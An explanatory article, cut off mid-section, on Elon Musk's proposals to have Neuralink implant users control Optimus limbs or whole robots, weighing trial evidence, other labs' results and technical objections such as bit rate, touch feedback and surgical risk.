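# Elon Musk's proposals to link Neuralink brain implants with Tesla's Optimus robot

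## What Musk has proposed

Neuralink is an American company that makes brain implants, and Optimus is a humanoid robot that the carmaker Tesla is developing. Elon Musk runs both companies. Since 2023 he has said several times that a person with a Neuralink implant could move a robotic arm or leg built from Optimus parts, or control an entire Optimus from a distance as though it were their own body. He has described the idea mainly in spoken remarks, on a Tesla earnings call in 2023 and in Neuralink presentations in 2024 and 2025, and has proposed several different machines for different kinds of user.

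### Implant, decoder and robot

Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016, according to AFP's *Musk's Neuralink eyes more test subjects for its brain tech* (2024). The Lex Fridman Podcast, which interviewed him in 2024, lists him as chief executive of both Neuralink and Tesla. Running both companies makes it much easier for him to promise a joint product than if they were unconnected.

Neuralink builds a brain-computer interface, a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Its N1 implant is a coin-sized wireless device that fills a round hole cut in the skull. Flexible threads, each thinner than a hair, run from the device into the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that plans and commands voluntary movement. The version Neuralink described in July 2024 had 64 threads with 16 electrodes each, or 1,024 electrodes in total, according to the transcript in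 Metacast's *Elon Musk Neuralink Update* (2024). A surgical robot inserts the threads because they are too fine to place by hand.

Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, lets a person operate a computer or phone by thought. Vance recounts in *The Merge* that Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first recipient in January 2024. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational and does not cure paralysis.

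The threads pick up electrical signals and nothing more. A man with a severed spinal cord can still intend to move his hand, and when he does, neurons in the hand area of his motor cortex still fire. (Neuralink finds that area before surgery by asking the candidate to imagine hand movements inside a brain scanner.) The decoder is the software that translates this recorded activity into an intended movement. It needs training first. The person attempts or imagines known movements, say left, right, up and down, while the software logs how busy each electrode is during each one. From those pairs it works out how much weight every channel should carry for every direction. In its simplest form the result is a weighted sum:

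v = Wx + b

Here x is the list of firing counts from all the electrodes over the last few hundredths of a second, W is the table of learned weights, b is a constant correction, and v is the velocity the cursor should have. The computer repeats the calculation many times a second, so the cursor moves smoothly. Working decoders are often more elaborate, but the same principle applies to a robot, with v holding the speeds of its joints. The equation is still easy to write down, but it is much harder to put into practice because v contains more numbers.

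Each number in v corresponds to one degree of freedom, meaning one independent way a machine can move, such as bending one joint. A cursor has two degrees of freedom, a human arm has seven from shoulder to wrist, and a humanoid robot with working hands has dozens.

Engineers also measure how much information a person can convey per second, known as the bit rate. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the right square out of 1,024, or 2 to the tenth power, takes ten bits. Someone who hits one such square every second achieves ten bits per second. Neuralink's team gave roughly that figure for its implant in July 2024, when only about 15 per cent of Arbaugh's channels worked because many threads had pulled back out of the tissue. They called it twice the previous record for controlling a cursor by brain signals. Their stated long-term aim was a megabit per second,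 100,000 times more.

Optimus is newer than Neuralink. Tesla began planning the humanoid robot in 2021, and three men had to push a prototype onto the stage when the company unveiled it in September 2022, according to Hetzner's *Elon Musk wants Tesla and Neuralink to build a cyborg body* (2023). Musk said at the time that Tesla would make millions of the robots and that each would cost less than $20,000 (Fortune, 2022). In September 2025 he wrote that Optimus would make up about 80 per cent of Tesla's value, and in January 2026 he announced that Tesla would stop making two of its car models and turn their factory space in Fremont, California, into an Optimus line with a long-term target of a million robots a year, Teslarati reports. Tesla intends Optimus to run on its own software, so the robot does not need the link to a brain implant that Musk has proposed.

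### The record from 2023 to 2026

Musk described the combination on Tesla's earnings call of 19 July 2023. Someone who had lost an arm or a leg, "or all arms or legs", would receive a Neuralink implant and robotic replacements. "We can give basically a cyborg body that is incredibly capable," he said, adding that the limbs might in the long term be better than biological ones. He called this a "sixty-thousand-dollar man", after *The Six Million Dollar Man*, the 1970s television series about a test pilot rebuilt with bionic parts. At the time, Tesla was still working on the actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints, and Neuralink had received permission for its first human study only two months before. Hetzner wrote that the companies were "still some distance" from demonstrating anything of the kind.

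Musk returned to the subject on 10 July 2024, in a Neuralink presentation streamed on X. By then one person had an implant. He said the "exciting possibility long term" was to combine parts of the Optimus robot with a Neuralink, and that "you could have basically cybernetic superpowers". Metacast's transcript is machine-made and does not label the speakers, but AFP reported this line as Musk's. He explained that motor commands that would have gone to a biological arm would go to the robotic arm. The speakers suggested, without giving any measurements, that the signal might reach a robotic hand slightly sooner than a natural one, so that a pianist could end up with a right hand faster than the left.

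The same presentation included a rather different idea, and the speakers moved between the two without noting the difference. They said that people with spinal cord injuries often ask above all to be able to scratch an itch on their own face or eat without someone feeding them. With an implant and an Optimus in the room, such a person could map brain signals directly onto the robot's arm, or could send the robot instructions over Bluetooth without speaking. Sending an instruction requires far less from the implant than steering an arm, because a short message is enough and the robot's software controls the movement.

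At a Neuralink presentation in late June 2025, Musk presented control of a whole robot as a proposal in its own right, saying that a person could "inhabit" Optimus. Geeks Around Globe's *Neuralink 2025*, a popular but not careful write-up, also links this event to his phrase about using the implant to "mentally remote" into the robot and to a comparison with Luke Skywalker, the *Star Wars* hero who loses a hand and receives a robotic one. Together, the phrase and the comparison again combine the idea of controlling a separate robot with that of wearing a robotic limb. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* also lists both limb replacement and full-body control of an Optimus among Musk's goals. The event included film of a participant moving an Optimus hand, a much more limited demonstration than either goal would require.

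The evidence for what Musk said in mid-2026 is thinner. On 18 June The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reported remarks circulating on social media in which he spoke of "superhuman cybernetic abilities" and of paralysed people walking again. Two weeks later Jin (2026), in *Neuralink + Optimus = кибер-тело за $60 000*, a Russian-language news item, gave a fuller version in which Neuralink would read signals from the brain, combine them with sensory feedback through the somatosensory cortex (the strip of brain next to the motor cortex that handles touch) and connect them to Optimus limbs, for about $60,000. Jin's stated source is an account on X, not a recording, and the item mistakes *The Six Million Dollar Man* for an episode of the cartoon *Futurama*. These problems make it a poor source for Musk's exact words, though it is decent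 evidence that the idea was circulating again.

The $60,000 price is the most concrete detail in the record. It is one hundredth of six million, and it first appeared in 2023 as a joke about the title of *The Six Million Dollar Man*. When the figure reappeared in 2026, it came with the same reference, so it may well be the old joke repeated and not a new estimate. Neither Hetzner nor Jin reports a breakdown or says whether the sum covers one limb or a whole set. If Tesla could sell a complete Optimus for under $20,000, a $60,000 budget would leave more than $40,000 for the implant, the brain surgery and the fitting of the limbs. The figure is a target rather than a quoted price, because the robot price was itself a forecast and Neuralink has no approved implant to sell.

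### Different machines for different people

Arbaugh's case shows why these proposals should be treated separately. He is paralysed from the neck down but has both legs, so a prosthetic leg would not help him. A separate Optimus beside his wheelchair could bring him a drink or scratch his face, if he were able to control it. Someone who has lost a leg but is otherwise healthy wants to walk, and a robot that walks on their behalf is a poor substitute. Jin's headline is about paralysed people walking again, but the text beneath it describes robotic legs for a person who has lost their own.

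An Optimus-derived limb is for amputees. It needs an implant over the part of the motor cortex that commands the missing limb, which is a constraint because Arbaugh's N1 records from the area for one hand. Neuralink's speakers said in 2024 that a second implant could add the other hand. A leg would need electrodes in another area. The limb also has to be light enough to wear, carry its own power and attach securely to the body. A leg has to keep its wearer upright as well, and a decoding error that would only misdirect a cursor could cause a fall. Musk has placed such limbs in the "long term" and gave no year in any of these statements.

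The "cyborg body" Musk described on the 2023 call is a full-body prosthetic, with robotic parts replacing most or all of a person's limbs. He described it for people who have lost all their arms or legs, a far smaller group than amputees in general. Every requirement is greater than for a single limb, because the decoder must handle four limbs at once and the machine must carry the wearer's trunk and head. It would make sense for a paralysed person with intact limbs only if surgeons first removed them, which Musk has not suggested. He gave no date for the cyborg body either.

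Controlling a whole robot avoids the mechanical problem of attaching robotic parts to the user's body. The robot carries its own weight and battery, and the user doesn't need to be able to move, so it suits people like Arbaugh. It does need a reliable radio link, a view through the robot's cameras and a way to control dozens of joints through a channel that carried about ten bits per second in 2024. Ideally, the user would also receive sensation from the robot. Neuralink's speakers gave the example of picking up an egg, where a person must feel their grip to avoid crushing it. That requires an implant that writes to the brain, by sending small electrical pulses into it, as well as reading from it. Arbaugh's implant only reads, but by 2024 Neuralink had demonstrated writing in monkeys, which moved their eyes towards flashes of light that the device produced by stimulating their visual cortex.

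Musk did not say when anyone would inhabit an Optimus. The closest thing to a timetable is Neuralink's hardware roadmap, which, according to Geeks Around Globe, calls for 25,000 channels by 2028, about 24 times as many as the N1 described in 2024. More channels should let a decoder distinguish more movements, but the channel count alone does not determine how many joints a person could control.

Healthy people are a possible third group of users. Musk's talk of "superpowers" and of people sitting down for a ten-minute automated implantation is plainly aimed beyond patients. It also fits his claim that humans need fast links to computers to keep up with AI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that the company hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, but that date is only for the implant, not for controlling a robot with it.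 A healthy user would also have to accept brain surgery for something that a headset and hand controllers can already partly do.

According to reports from late 2025, Musk has also talked about copying a person's mind into an Optimus. The proposals above need only movement signals, which the person uses to control a limb or a remote robot. A copy would need a record of memory and character from across the brain, which electrodes in one patch of motor cortex cannot supply, and it would then run without the person.

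Another goal, often mentioned alongside the robot proposals, does not involve a robot. Neuralink wants to send signals from the motor cortex past a spinal injury to a second implant below it, so that a paralysed person could move their own arms and legs. The company's speakers said in 2024 that early work had restored natural-looking limb movement in animals, but told viewers not to expect a human version soon. Musk says that paralysed people will walk again, and this is the proposal that would let them do so on their own legs.

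## The case for: people already move robot arms by thought

People with Neuralink implants have been moving robotic arms by thought since early 2025, and some have used one to eat and drink. Supporters of Musk's proposals argue that people who can do this should also be able to move an Optimus arm, because both arms are sets of motors that a computer controls by sending them numbers. Laboratories unconnected with Musk have also used brain signals to drive robotic legs, a four-limb exoskeleton and, as early as 2008, a humanoid robot. Supporters conclude that the remaining work is engineering.

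### From a thought to a moving arm

Alex Conley was a mechanic and handyman until he fractured two vertebrae in his neck and lost movement in his torso and all four limbs. He was the second person to receive Neuralink's N1 implant and the first to operate a robotic arm with it, according to *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*, an account from Barrow Neurological Institute, the Phoenix hospital that works with the company on the arm.

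Conley's training began on a computer screen. In open-loop calibration, the software carries out a virtual task while he imagines making the movements himself, and his brain signals don't yet control anything. He repeats these sessions day after day while Neuralink's engineers retrain the decoder, sometimes overnight. After one night of retraining, Conley says, the arm "worked 10 times better than it did the day before". This is his impression, not a measured result, though he knows the system well enough to have suggested improvements that the engineers had not thought of.

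Once the decoder is trained, Conley controls the robot arm by thinking about moving his own. Jake Paul, a mechanical engineer on the team, describes the thought as "I'm going to take my arm and move left." The decoder turns the resulting brain activity into a direction for the robot's hand, much as it would for a cursor, but in three dimensions. The robot's software then calculates the joint angles that put the hand where it should go, a step called inverse kinematics.

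A simplified arm with only a shoulder and an elbow is enough to show the calculation. Call the length of the upper arm a, the length of the forearm b, and the distance from shoulder to hand r. The elbow must then bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

cos θ = (r² − a² − b²) / 2ab

If both segments are 30 centimetres long and the hand is 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder, the formula gives an elbow bend of 120 degrees. Moving the hand straight forward to about 42 centimetres requires reducing that bend to 90 degrees and turning the shoulder by 15 degrees. The user thinks only "forward", and the software continually calculates both angles as the hand moves.

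This division of labour is probably supporters' best technical argument. As long as the user only has to indicate where the hand should go, the implant doesn't have to decode any more for an arm with seven joints than for an arm with two. The method also works with other machines. To use an Optimus arm instead of the study's, engineers would enter new segment lengths and joint limits, and could leave most of the decoder unchanged. Turning the wrist and closing the fingers would still need separate signals.

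### What CONVOY participants have done

Conley's arm is part of the CONVOY study (NCT06710626), Neuralink's feasibility trial of assistive devices controlled through the N1. The study aims to find out whether participants can modulate their brain activity well enough to control devices such as a robotic arm, and how effective, consistent and safe that control is. Neuralink planned for three participants, all by invitation, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Control of Assistive Devices Via Brain-Computer Interface Technology (CONVOY)*. Each must already have the implant and be enrolled in PRIME, Neuralink's earlier trial of the implant itself. A second copy of the registry entry, *Control of Assistive Devices Via Brain-Computer Interface Technology*, gives a start date of 24 November 2024, a completion date of May 2031 and a single site, Barrow.

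CONVOY has no comparison group, and participants and researchers both know who is using the arm. That matters less than it would in a drug trial, because a placebo effect could not enable someone to pick up a cup with a robotic arm. A more important limitation is that the study's rules exclude anyone whose implant has performed poorly. Its results can show what people with a well-functioning implant can do with an arm, but not how many implant recipients could do the same.

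In early 2025, Musk shared a video of a robotic arm writing the word "Convoy", although The Debrief noted at the time that it was unclear who was controlling it. Later evidence is better because it names the people involved. Michael Lawton, Barrow's president, says that Conley can use the arm to turn on a light switch, open a door or move something in front of him. A Neuralink video from around the end of October 2025 shows Conley operating household appliances, according to Teslarati's *Neuralink Head of Surgery teases exciting Tesla Optimus update*.

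Nick Wray, the eighth person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The Dallas Express, citing his posts on X, reports that he used a robot arm for three eight-hour days. In that time he picked up a cup, put on a hat, microwaved food and opened a refrigerator, and one clip shows the arm lifting a cup to his mouth. These tasks are close to what Musk wants paralysed people to be able to do with an Optimus. The eight-hour days also suggest that a person can keep using the arm through a working day, although Wray doesn't say in his posts how many attempts failed or how much the team helped.

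Another participant, Rocky Stoutenburgh, has been almost completely paralysed since 2006. In a video described in HealthExec's *Neuralink users reveal power to move robotic arms, play video games*, he brings a robotic arm to his face and kisses it. The arm was remotely connected, so the same commands could also be sent to a whole robot elsewhere in the room.

On 19 November 2026 Musk reported that some Neuralink users could now feed themselves with a robotic arm. *Elon Musk reveals some Neuralink users can now feed themselves* (Mark, 2026) relays the statement as a headline with two links to X, and doesn't give the number of users or how often they succeeded. The claim is plausible, but the ability was not new. Neuralink's January 2026 update had already described Wray feeding himself and gesturing with the arm, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Musk's wording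 suggests that more than one person can now do it.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of videos and personal accounts. The exceptions are Wray's scores on two dexterity tests often used with stroke patients, and those come from his own post, not a published paper. In one five-minute test he moved 39 cylinders across a table, or about one every eight seconds. In another he flipped five puzzle-like pegs, or one a minute. The Dallas Express calls these scores new records but doesn't give the earlier ones. The cylinder score is good evidence that he can grasp, carry and release an object many times in a row, but the peg score suggests that fine manipulation is much slower.

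The supporters' case also rests partly on how it feels to use the arm, because Musk promises a machine that a person can "inhabit". Tesla North's *Neuralink Patients Describe Brain Implant as “Life-Changing” in New Video* (2026) quotes a participant in an April 2026 Neuralink video who called it "incredible to be able to just gesture with an arm again". Wray similarly said that he would be able to talk with his hands again. Gesturing has little practical use for someone who can already type by thought, so it seems that both of them value the arm as more than a tool for fetching objects.

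### Wheelchairs and the pivotal trial

Wray also tried driving his wheelchair through the implant and wrote afterwards, "I did really well!" A wheelchair needs only two continuous commands, speed and turning, so decoding them is more like decoding cursor movements than arm movements. The test is still useful evidence for whole-robot control, because the same two commands could send an Optimus across a kitchen, provided that the robot's own software handles its balance and footsteps. The user could then switch to controlling its arm. A person who can drive a wheelchair and operate a robotic arm has therefore practised, separately, the two main skills a household robot would require.

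The pivotal trial that the FDA cleared in November 2026 supports the case less directly. Neuralink calls the trial LINK and describes it as the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. It is for people with ALS, and Silverman says its purpose is to let them control digital devices such as computers. Neuralink did not announce how many people will take part or how long the trial will run. LINK will not test whether anyone can control a robotic arm or an Optimus, but if it leads to an approved implant, it would remove one large obstacle to any robot product.

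### Arms, legs and whole robots in other laboratories

Academic researchers reached many of these milestones well before Neuralink did, and published measurements. In 2012 the BrainGate group, a collaboration of American universities and hospitals, reported in *Nature* that Cathy Hutchinson, paralysed by a stroke almost 15 years earlier, had used a robotic arm to drink coffee from a bottle, succeeding in four of six attempts. Later that year a University of Pittsburgh team led by Jennifer Collinger and Andrew Schwartz reported in *The Lancet* that Jan Scheuermann had controlled seven degrees of freedom of a robotic arm at once: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for its grip. Scheuermann also fed herself chocolate with the arm. After 13 weeks of training, her average success rate on target-reaching tasks was 91.6 per cent, against about 6 per cent expected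 by chance.

These results make Musk's announcement about self-feeding somewhat less novel, but they strengthen the underlying claim. Scheuermann's implants had fewer than 200 electrodes between them, less than a fifth of the N1's total. Her signals also traveled through connectors in her skull and cables that tied her to laboratory equipment. Neuralink's implant is wireless, which makes it far more realistic for someone to use a robot arm at home every day.

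Keeping a decoder accurate over time has been a persistent problem for the whole field. The brain activity for a given imagined movement shifts slightly from day to day, so a decoder trained on Monday gets worse during the week. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) addressed this in a study published in *Cell* in March 2025. A man paralysed by a stroke, who had electrodes resting on the surface of his brain, imagined simple movements over many days. The team tracked how the signals drifted, then built a model that accounted for the drift.

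He practised on a virtual arm, then used a real one to pick up and move objects and operate a water dispenser. The system worked for seven months, far longer than earlier versions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI-Powered Brain Implant Lets Paralyzed Man Control Robotic Arm*. This matters for Musk's proposals because a household robot would be of little use if an engineer had to retrain its decoder every day.

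Decoded movement signals can also go to a person's own muscles instead of a robot. Smithsonian Magazine describes a paralysed man, Keith Thomas, whose experimental implant has restored some movement and feeling in his hands. The algorithm interpreted his brain signals with 85 per cent accuracy, and after 35 weeks his right arm was 86 per cent stronger and his left 62 per cent stronger. He can pet his dog, wipe his face and sometimes feed himself. His case supports the Optimus proposals by adding to the evidence that a decoder can recover what a paralysed person intends, but it also suggests that some of the people Musk wants to help may prefer to regain the use of their own arms.

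All these systems control arms. The best-known work on legs comes from Grenoble, where Alim-Louis Benabid and his colleagues placed two 64-electrode implants on the membrane covering the brain of a paralysed 28-year-old man. They reported in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2019 that he could use a four-limb exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn around the body. In the laboratory he succeeded in 70.9 per cent of tasks that involved reaching with both arms and rotating his wrists, using up to eight degrees of freedom. He could also use his brain signals to start and stop a walking programme, but he did not control each step. A ceiling harness kept the frame from falling.

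One man used brain signals to operate two robotic arms and two robotic legs attached to him, which is the closest result in the literature to Musk's "cyborg body". This took about two years of training and experiments. The system relied on the approach that supporters propose for Optimus, in which the person decides when to walk and software controls the leg movements.

Brain control of a separate humanoid robot is older still. In January 2008 Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University in North Carolina put a rhesus monkey named Idoya on a treadmill, with electrodes recording from the leg areas of her brain. The researchers used a decoder to predict the position of her legs from that activity and sent the predictions over the internet to a humanoid robot in Kyoto, Japan, whose legs moved in step with hers. Idoya watched the robot's legs on a screen. When the researchers stopped the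 treadmill, she stood still but kept watching, and the robot walked for about three more minutes, controlled only by her brain signals.

The experiment is strong evidence that distance is not a serious obstacle and that an animal can keep a remote body moving without moving its own. But walking on a treadmill is repetitive, so it is much easier to predict than the varied tasks a person would want a robot to do in a house. Idoya also had healthy legs, so the team could train the decoder on real steps, which isn't possible with a paralysed user.

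In December 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury had used a brain implant to steer a wheelchair outdoors and to direct a four-legged robot that collected his food deliveries. The robot had no hands and its own software kept it upright, so the man only had to choose where it went. Even so, he used his implant to send a separate robot on a useful errand, which is much the same as what Musk has proposed with a more capable robot.

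### What Tesla and Neuralink have built together

The joint work between Musk's two companies is much more limited than the research around it. At Neuralink's presentation in June 2025, Conley played rock-paper-scissors against his uncle with a hand he controlled by thought. Tesla North described it as a robotic hand, but Neuralink's own post, quoted by Geeks Around Globe, called it a virtual one. Conley also moved the real Optimus hand. This is the most direct evidence that the two products can work together, although the film came with no figures for accuracy or speed.

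Neuralink also said in June 2025 that it was working with Tesla on a robotic limb for Conley to use in daily life. He still has both arms, so it would not be a prosthesis of the kind Musk described for amputees. Conley describes "a robotic arm sitting on the side of their chair", a more modest design and probably a more practical one, because the wheelchair can carry the weight and the battery. If Tesla and Neuralink deliver it, it would be their first joint product.

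A few months later, Hussain hinted at plans for the whole robot. When someone on X asked whether Neuralink would train its patients with Optimus, he replied, "We're starting simple, but this will happen very soon!" Hussain is Neuralink's head of surgery mechanical engineering, though Teslarati's headline calls him its head of surgery. He is close to the work, so his reply deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it was a casual answer on social media and not a company commitment. By early December 2026, more than a year later, neither company appeared to have publicly shown an implant user controlling a complete Optimus.

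A large joint programme might also show up in Tesla's financial disclosures. Tesla reported $573 million in dealings with related companies in an amendment to its annual report for 2025. Electrek (2026) listed the other parties as SpaceX, xAI, X, The Boring Company and a security firm that Musk owns, but not Neuralink. Neuralink's absence is only weak evidence against a joint programme, because US rules require companies to disclose such transactions only above $120,000, and engineers at two firms can share a robot hand without either firm paying the other.

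## The case against: what separates one arm from a whole body

Most informed critics say that the idea is early, that Musk oversells it, or that many of the people he wants to help don't need brain surgery. Few say that a brain implant could never move an Optimus. The scientists who have commented publicly have usually judged either the implant or the robot alone, so their conclusions apply only partly to his proposals to link them.

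### Impossible, or just early?

Hetzner wrote in Fortune in July 2023 that the idea was early. He compared it to the Hyperloop, a high-speed transport tube that Musk had said in 2015 was not that hard to build, and left open whether the cyborg body would fare any better. He also wrote that Neuralink had not shown that its chip had any real use. This criticism was fair at the time, but people have since used the implant to control computers and feed themselves.

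Futurism was harsher in November 2025, after Hussain said that work with Optimus would happen "very soon". In *Neuralink Head of Surgery Says Robot-Human Interface Happening “Very Soon”*, Wilkins wrote that it was unclear how such an interface would work. He called Optimus "an absolute mess" and did not expect a brain interface to control a humanoid flawlessly, "at least not Elon Musk's". His objection about the interface is weak, because the CONVOY arm already shows how it could work, but his complaint about the robot is much stronger. dev.ua's *Neuralink promised to connect the brain to a robot "very soon"*, which retells the Futurism story, is milder. It says full control of a humanoid is a long way off because it needs stable signals, safer surgery and transparent testing.

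Among neuroscientists, Christof Koch came closest to a fundamental objection. *Elon Musk claims Neuralink's brain implants will 'save' memories like photos* (Kahn, Vanian and Khan, 2022) reports that he called the obstacles facing Neuralink "fundamental science problems". Supporters of the Optimus proposals think that only engineering remains. Koch was speaking before Musk proposed the combination and before anyone had an N1 implant. Since then, reading intended arm movements has turned out to be largely an engineering problem, but giving someone a sense of touch and balance from a machine still looks more like a fundamental science problem.

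Dinesh Kumar, an engineer at RMIT University in Melbourne, said in May 2023 that Neuralink's promises were "simply misleading", according to RMIT's *Elon Musk’s brain-implant company, Neuralink, is misleading on its promises*. He also said that its technology had gone further than anyone else's. Miguel Nicolelis, whose laboratory had a monkey drive a humanoid robot in 2008, dismissed the company's work as "just marketing, just theater" in Inverse's *Neuralink hasn't done anything that I consider innovative at all*. He objects that others did the work first and that implants which scar the brain may be unnecessary, but he doesn't dispute that brain signals can move a robot.

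Roboticists have criticized Optimus more harshly than neuroscientists have criticized the implant. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot and taught at MIT, called Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" in a September 2025 essay. *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also covers the essay. Brooks mainly argues that companies train humanoids largely on video of people at work, which doesn't record what their hands feel. Ludovic Righetti of New York University noticed that almost every shot in a Tesla promotional film lasted two or three seconds. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, he says that cuts like these usually suggest a robot isn't performing the task well. The same caution applies to Neuralink's clips of robotic arms, though less so given Wray's eight-hour days and test scores.

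### How much information a body needs

Neuralink's figure of about 10 bits per second comes from moving a cursor onto squares. Optimus has far more to control. Its body has 28 main joints, and the hand Tesla showed in 2024 has 22 degrees of freedom, so a robot with two such hands has about 70. Suppose the user chooses one of eight speeds for each joint, which takes 3 bits, and updates every choice ten times a second:

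70 × 3 × 10 = 2,100 bits per second

That is 210 times the cursor rate. At 10 bits per second, setting every joint once would take 21 seconds, and a robot that relied on its user for balance would fall long before then.

*Think Fast*, from the rival company Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's own implant, which it puts at 10 to 20 times what Neuralink or BrainGate have demonstrated in clinical trials. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound, and calculated how much information the recordings contained about the tones. This is a good test of how much information the hardware can pick up, but the sheep were hearing sounds, not trying to control anything. A person might not be able to produce deliberate commands anywhere near as fast. Even at 200 bits per second, setting all 70 joints would take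 about one second.

Delay also makes control harder. In a Paradromics demonstration, a video game became clumsy with 200 milliseconds of added delay and unplayable with 500. Paradromics' implant adds only 56 milliseconds at its top rate, but someone controlling a distant Optimus would also have to wait for the radio link, the robot's motors and the returning video.

Supporters can fairly reply that 2,100 bits per second is an overestimate. The same calculation gives 210 bits per second for an arm with seven degrees of freedom, yet Jan Scheuermann controlled seven at once in 2012 with fewer than 200 electrodes. Real movements are smooth and joints tend to move together, so each new command is partly predictable from the last. Able-bodied people don't consciously set 70 joints either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology have estimated that deliberate human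 behaviour, such as typing, runs at about 10 bits per second. The brain and spinal cord work out the remaining details, and a robot's software would have to do the same.

Choosing one of 1,000 ready-made actions takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so a user could send "pick up that cup" in about one second at the cursor rate. In this approach, called shared autonomy, the person gives the intention and the robot's software carries out the details. With NOIR, a system built at Stanford University, people wearing electrode caps completed 20 household activities by choosing an object and an action for a robot to carry out. Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in 2025 that a paralysed participant could complete a block-moving task with a robotic arm only with help from software that guessed his goal. He also wore an electrode cap, which picks up much weaker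 signals than an implant does.

People can also direct more than one arm with few commands. *Intuitive control of supernumerary robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded neural interface* (2025), from Imperial College London, describes a system that decoded four extra degrees of freedom and used them to command two additional robotic arms while the person's own arms worked normally. Performance improved significantly after three days of training. Four degrees of freedom is far fewer than 70, but it may be enough if the software is good.

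With shared autonomy, it is unclear how much of the movement is still the person's own. Someone can choose "wave" from a menu, but software controls how the robot waves. That is probably fine for fetching a drink, but it is much less satisfying for gesturing, which Wray and another participant especially valued. It also falls well short of Musk's promise that a person could "inhabit" the robot. The software can also misidentify what the user wants and pick up the wrong cup, so the user needs a quick way to stop it.

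A menu also weakens the case for surgery, because if ten bits per second are enough, many paralysed people could give the same instructions by voice or with an eye tracker. The implant's advantage is greatest when the user continuously steers the robot's hand, as Conley does. It is also valuable to people with ALS who are losing their speech and may eventually lose control of their eyes.

### Touch and balance

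Sending feedback from the robot to the brain is harder than sending commands to the robot. In 2021 researchers at the University of Pittsburgh electrically stimulated the touch area of Nathan Copeland's brain whenever his robotic hand touched an object. Copeland, who is paralysed, took a median of 20.9 seconds to grasp and move objects by sight alone, and 10.2 seconds with touch added.

Two studies in 2025 produced richer sensations. Giacomo Valle and his colleagues reported in *Science* that stimulation through several electrodes in timed patterns made people with spinal cord injuries feel edges, curves and movement across a fingertip. In a Pittsburgh study, three paralysed participants adjusted the stimulation themselves until it resembled touching particular objects, such as a cat or a key. They could identify the object from the sensation alone 35 per cent of the time, compared with 20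 per cent by chance. This is better than guessing, but someone with that accuracy would have great trouble finding a key in a pocket by touch.

A secure grip depends on noticing when an object begins to slip and tightening the fingers within a fraction of a second. Brain stimulation can currently give users only a coarse sense of slipping, and the N1 implant that CONVOY participants use to control the arm gives them none. Optimus may not be able to detect slipping reliably either. Tesla is developing a replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building touch sensors into the hand, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026).

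Supporters can answer that the robot doesn't have to pass every sensation to the user. Its fingers could tighten automatically, much as a person's do, and Conley and Wray already do useful things with the arm by watching it. This argument is convincing for gripping a cup, but less so for holding a child's hand.

Balance is a bigger gap. People stay upright by combining signals from the inner ear with pressure on their feet and the position of their joints. If a user sat in a wheelchair while the Optimus leaned forward, their inner ear would signal that they were sitting still, so the robot would have to balance itself. An amputee with one robotic leg has a working inner ear but can't feel the floor through that foot. Someone with a full-body prosthetic would need feedback from every limb, and no human study has come close to providing that much through the brain.

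### Threads and surgery

Most of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain pulled back within weeks of his operation in January 2024. A scientist had warned in Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Has Implanted Its First Chip in a Human Brain* that a company that releases results piecemeal may announce a signal and then lose it. Arbaugh later said his device "didn't work so well anymore".

Neuralink acknowledged the problem in May 2024. Its engineers left the implant in place and changed the software to use the combined activity of many neurons near each electrode instead of the spikes of individual cells. Arbaugh's cursor speed recovered and then passed its earlier level. For later patients, the company planned to insert threads deeper, leave a smaller gap between the implant and the brain, and limit the air that enters the skull during surgery. It said that Conley's threads had not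 retracted.

This is encouraging evidence that the original fault was fixable, but it doesn't show how long an implant will last, because even Arbaugh's is less than three years old. A person who loses a leg at 30 may need a replacement for 50 years. Matt Angle, who runs the Neuralink competitor Paradromics, told Scientific American that polymer electrodes like Neuralink's don't last as long in the body as inorganic ones. According to Signals Blog, flexible threads have an advantage over older, rigid electrodes, which damaged blood vessels and lost signal as scar tissue formed. But flexible threads can scar tissue too, and Bryan Jones of the University of Utah warned in Popular Science's *Brain interfaces aren’t nearly as easy as Elon Musk makes them seem* that the scarring might change how nearby circuits work. Another researcher there asked whether surgeons could remove the threads intact.

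The risk grows with the ambition of the machine. A cyborg body would probably need several implants. If each implant carried, say, a 3 per cent chance of a serious complication, and those chances were independent, the risk from four would be

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5 per cent

The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and surgeons might lower the total by placing several implants in one operation.

BrainGate has the best long-term safety record, and it is fairly reassuring. Its 2023 report covered 14 people who had lived with implants for a combined 12,203 days. Six of the 68 device-related problems were serious, but none caused death, permanent disability or an infection inside the skull. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that risk for a robot that can feed them. The risk is much harder to justify for an amputee who can control a good limb without a brain implant.

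### Why most amputees don't need a brain implant

Someone who has lost an arm usually still has the nerves that controlled it. When they try to close the missing hand, the command travels down the spinal cord to the end of the stump, where surgeons can intercept it without opening the skull.

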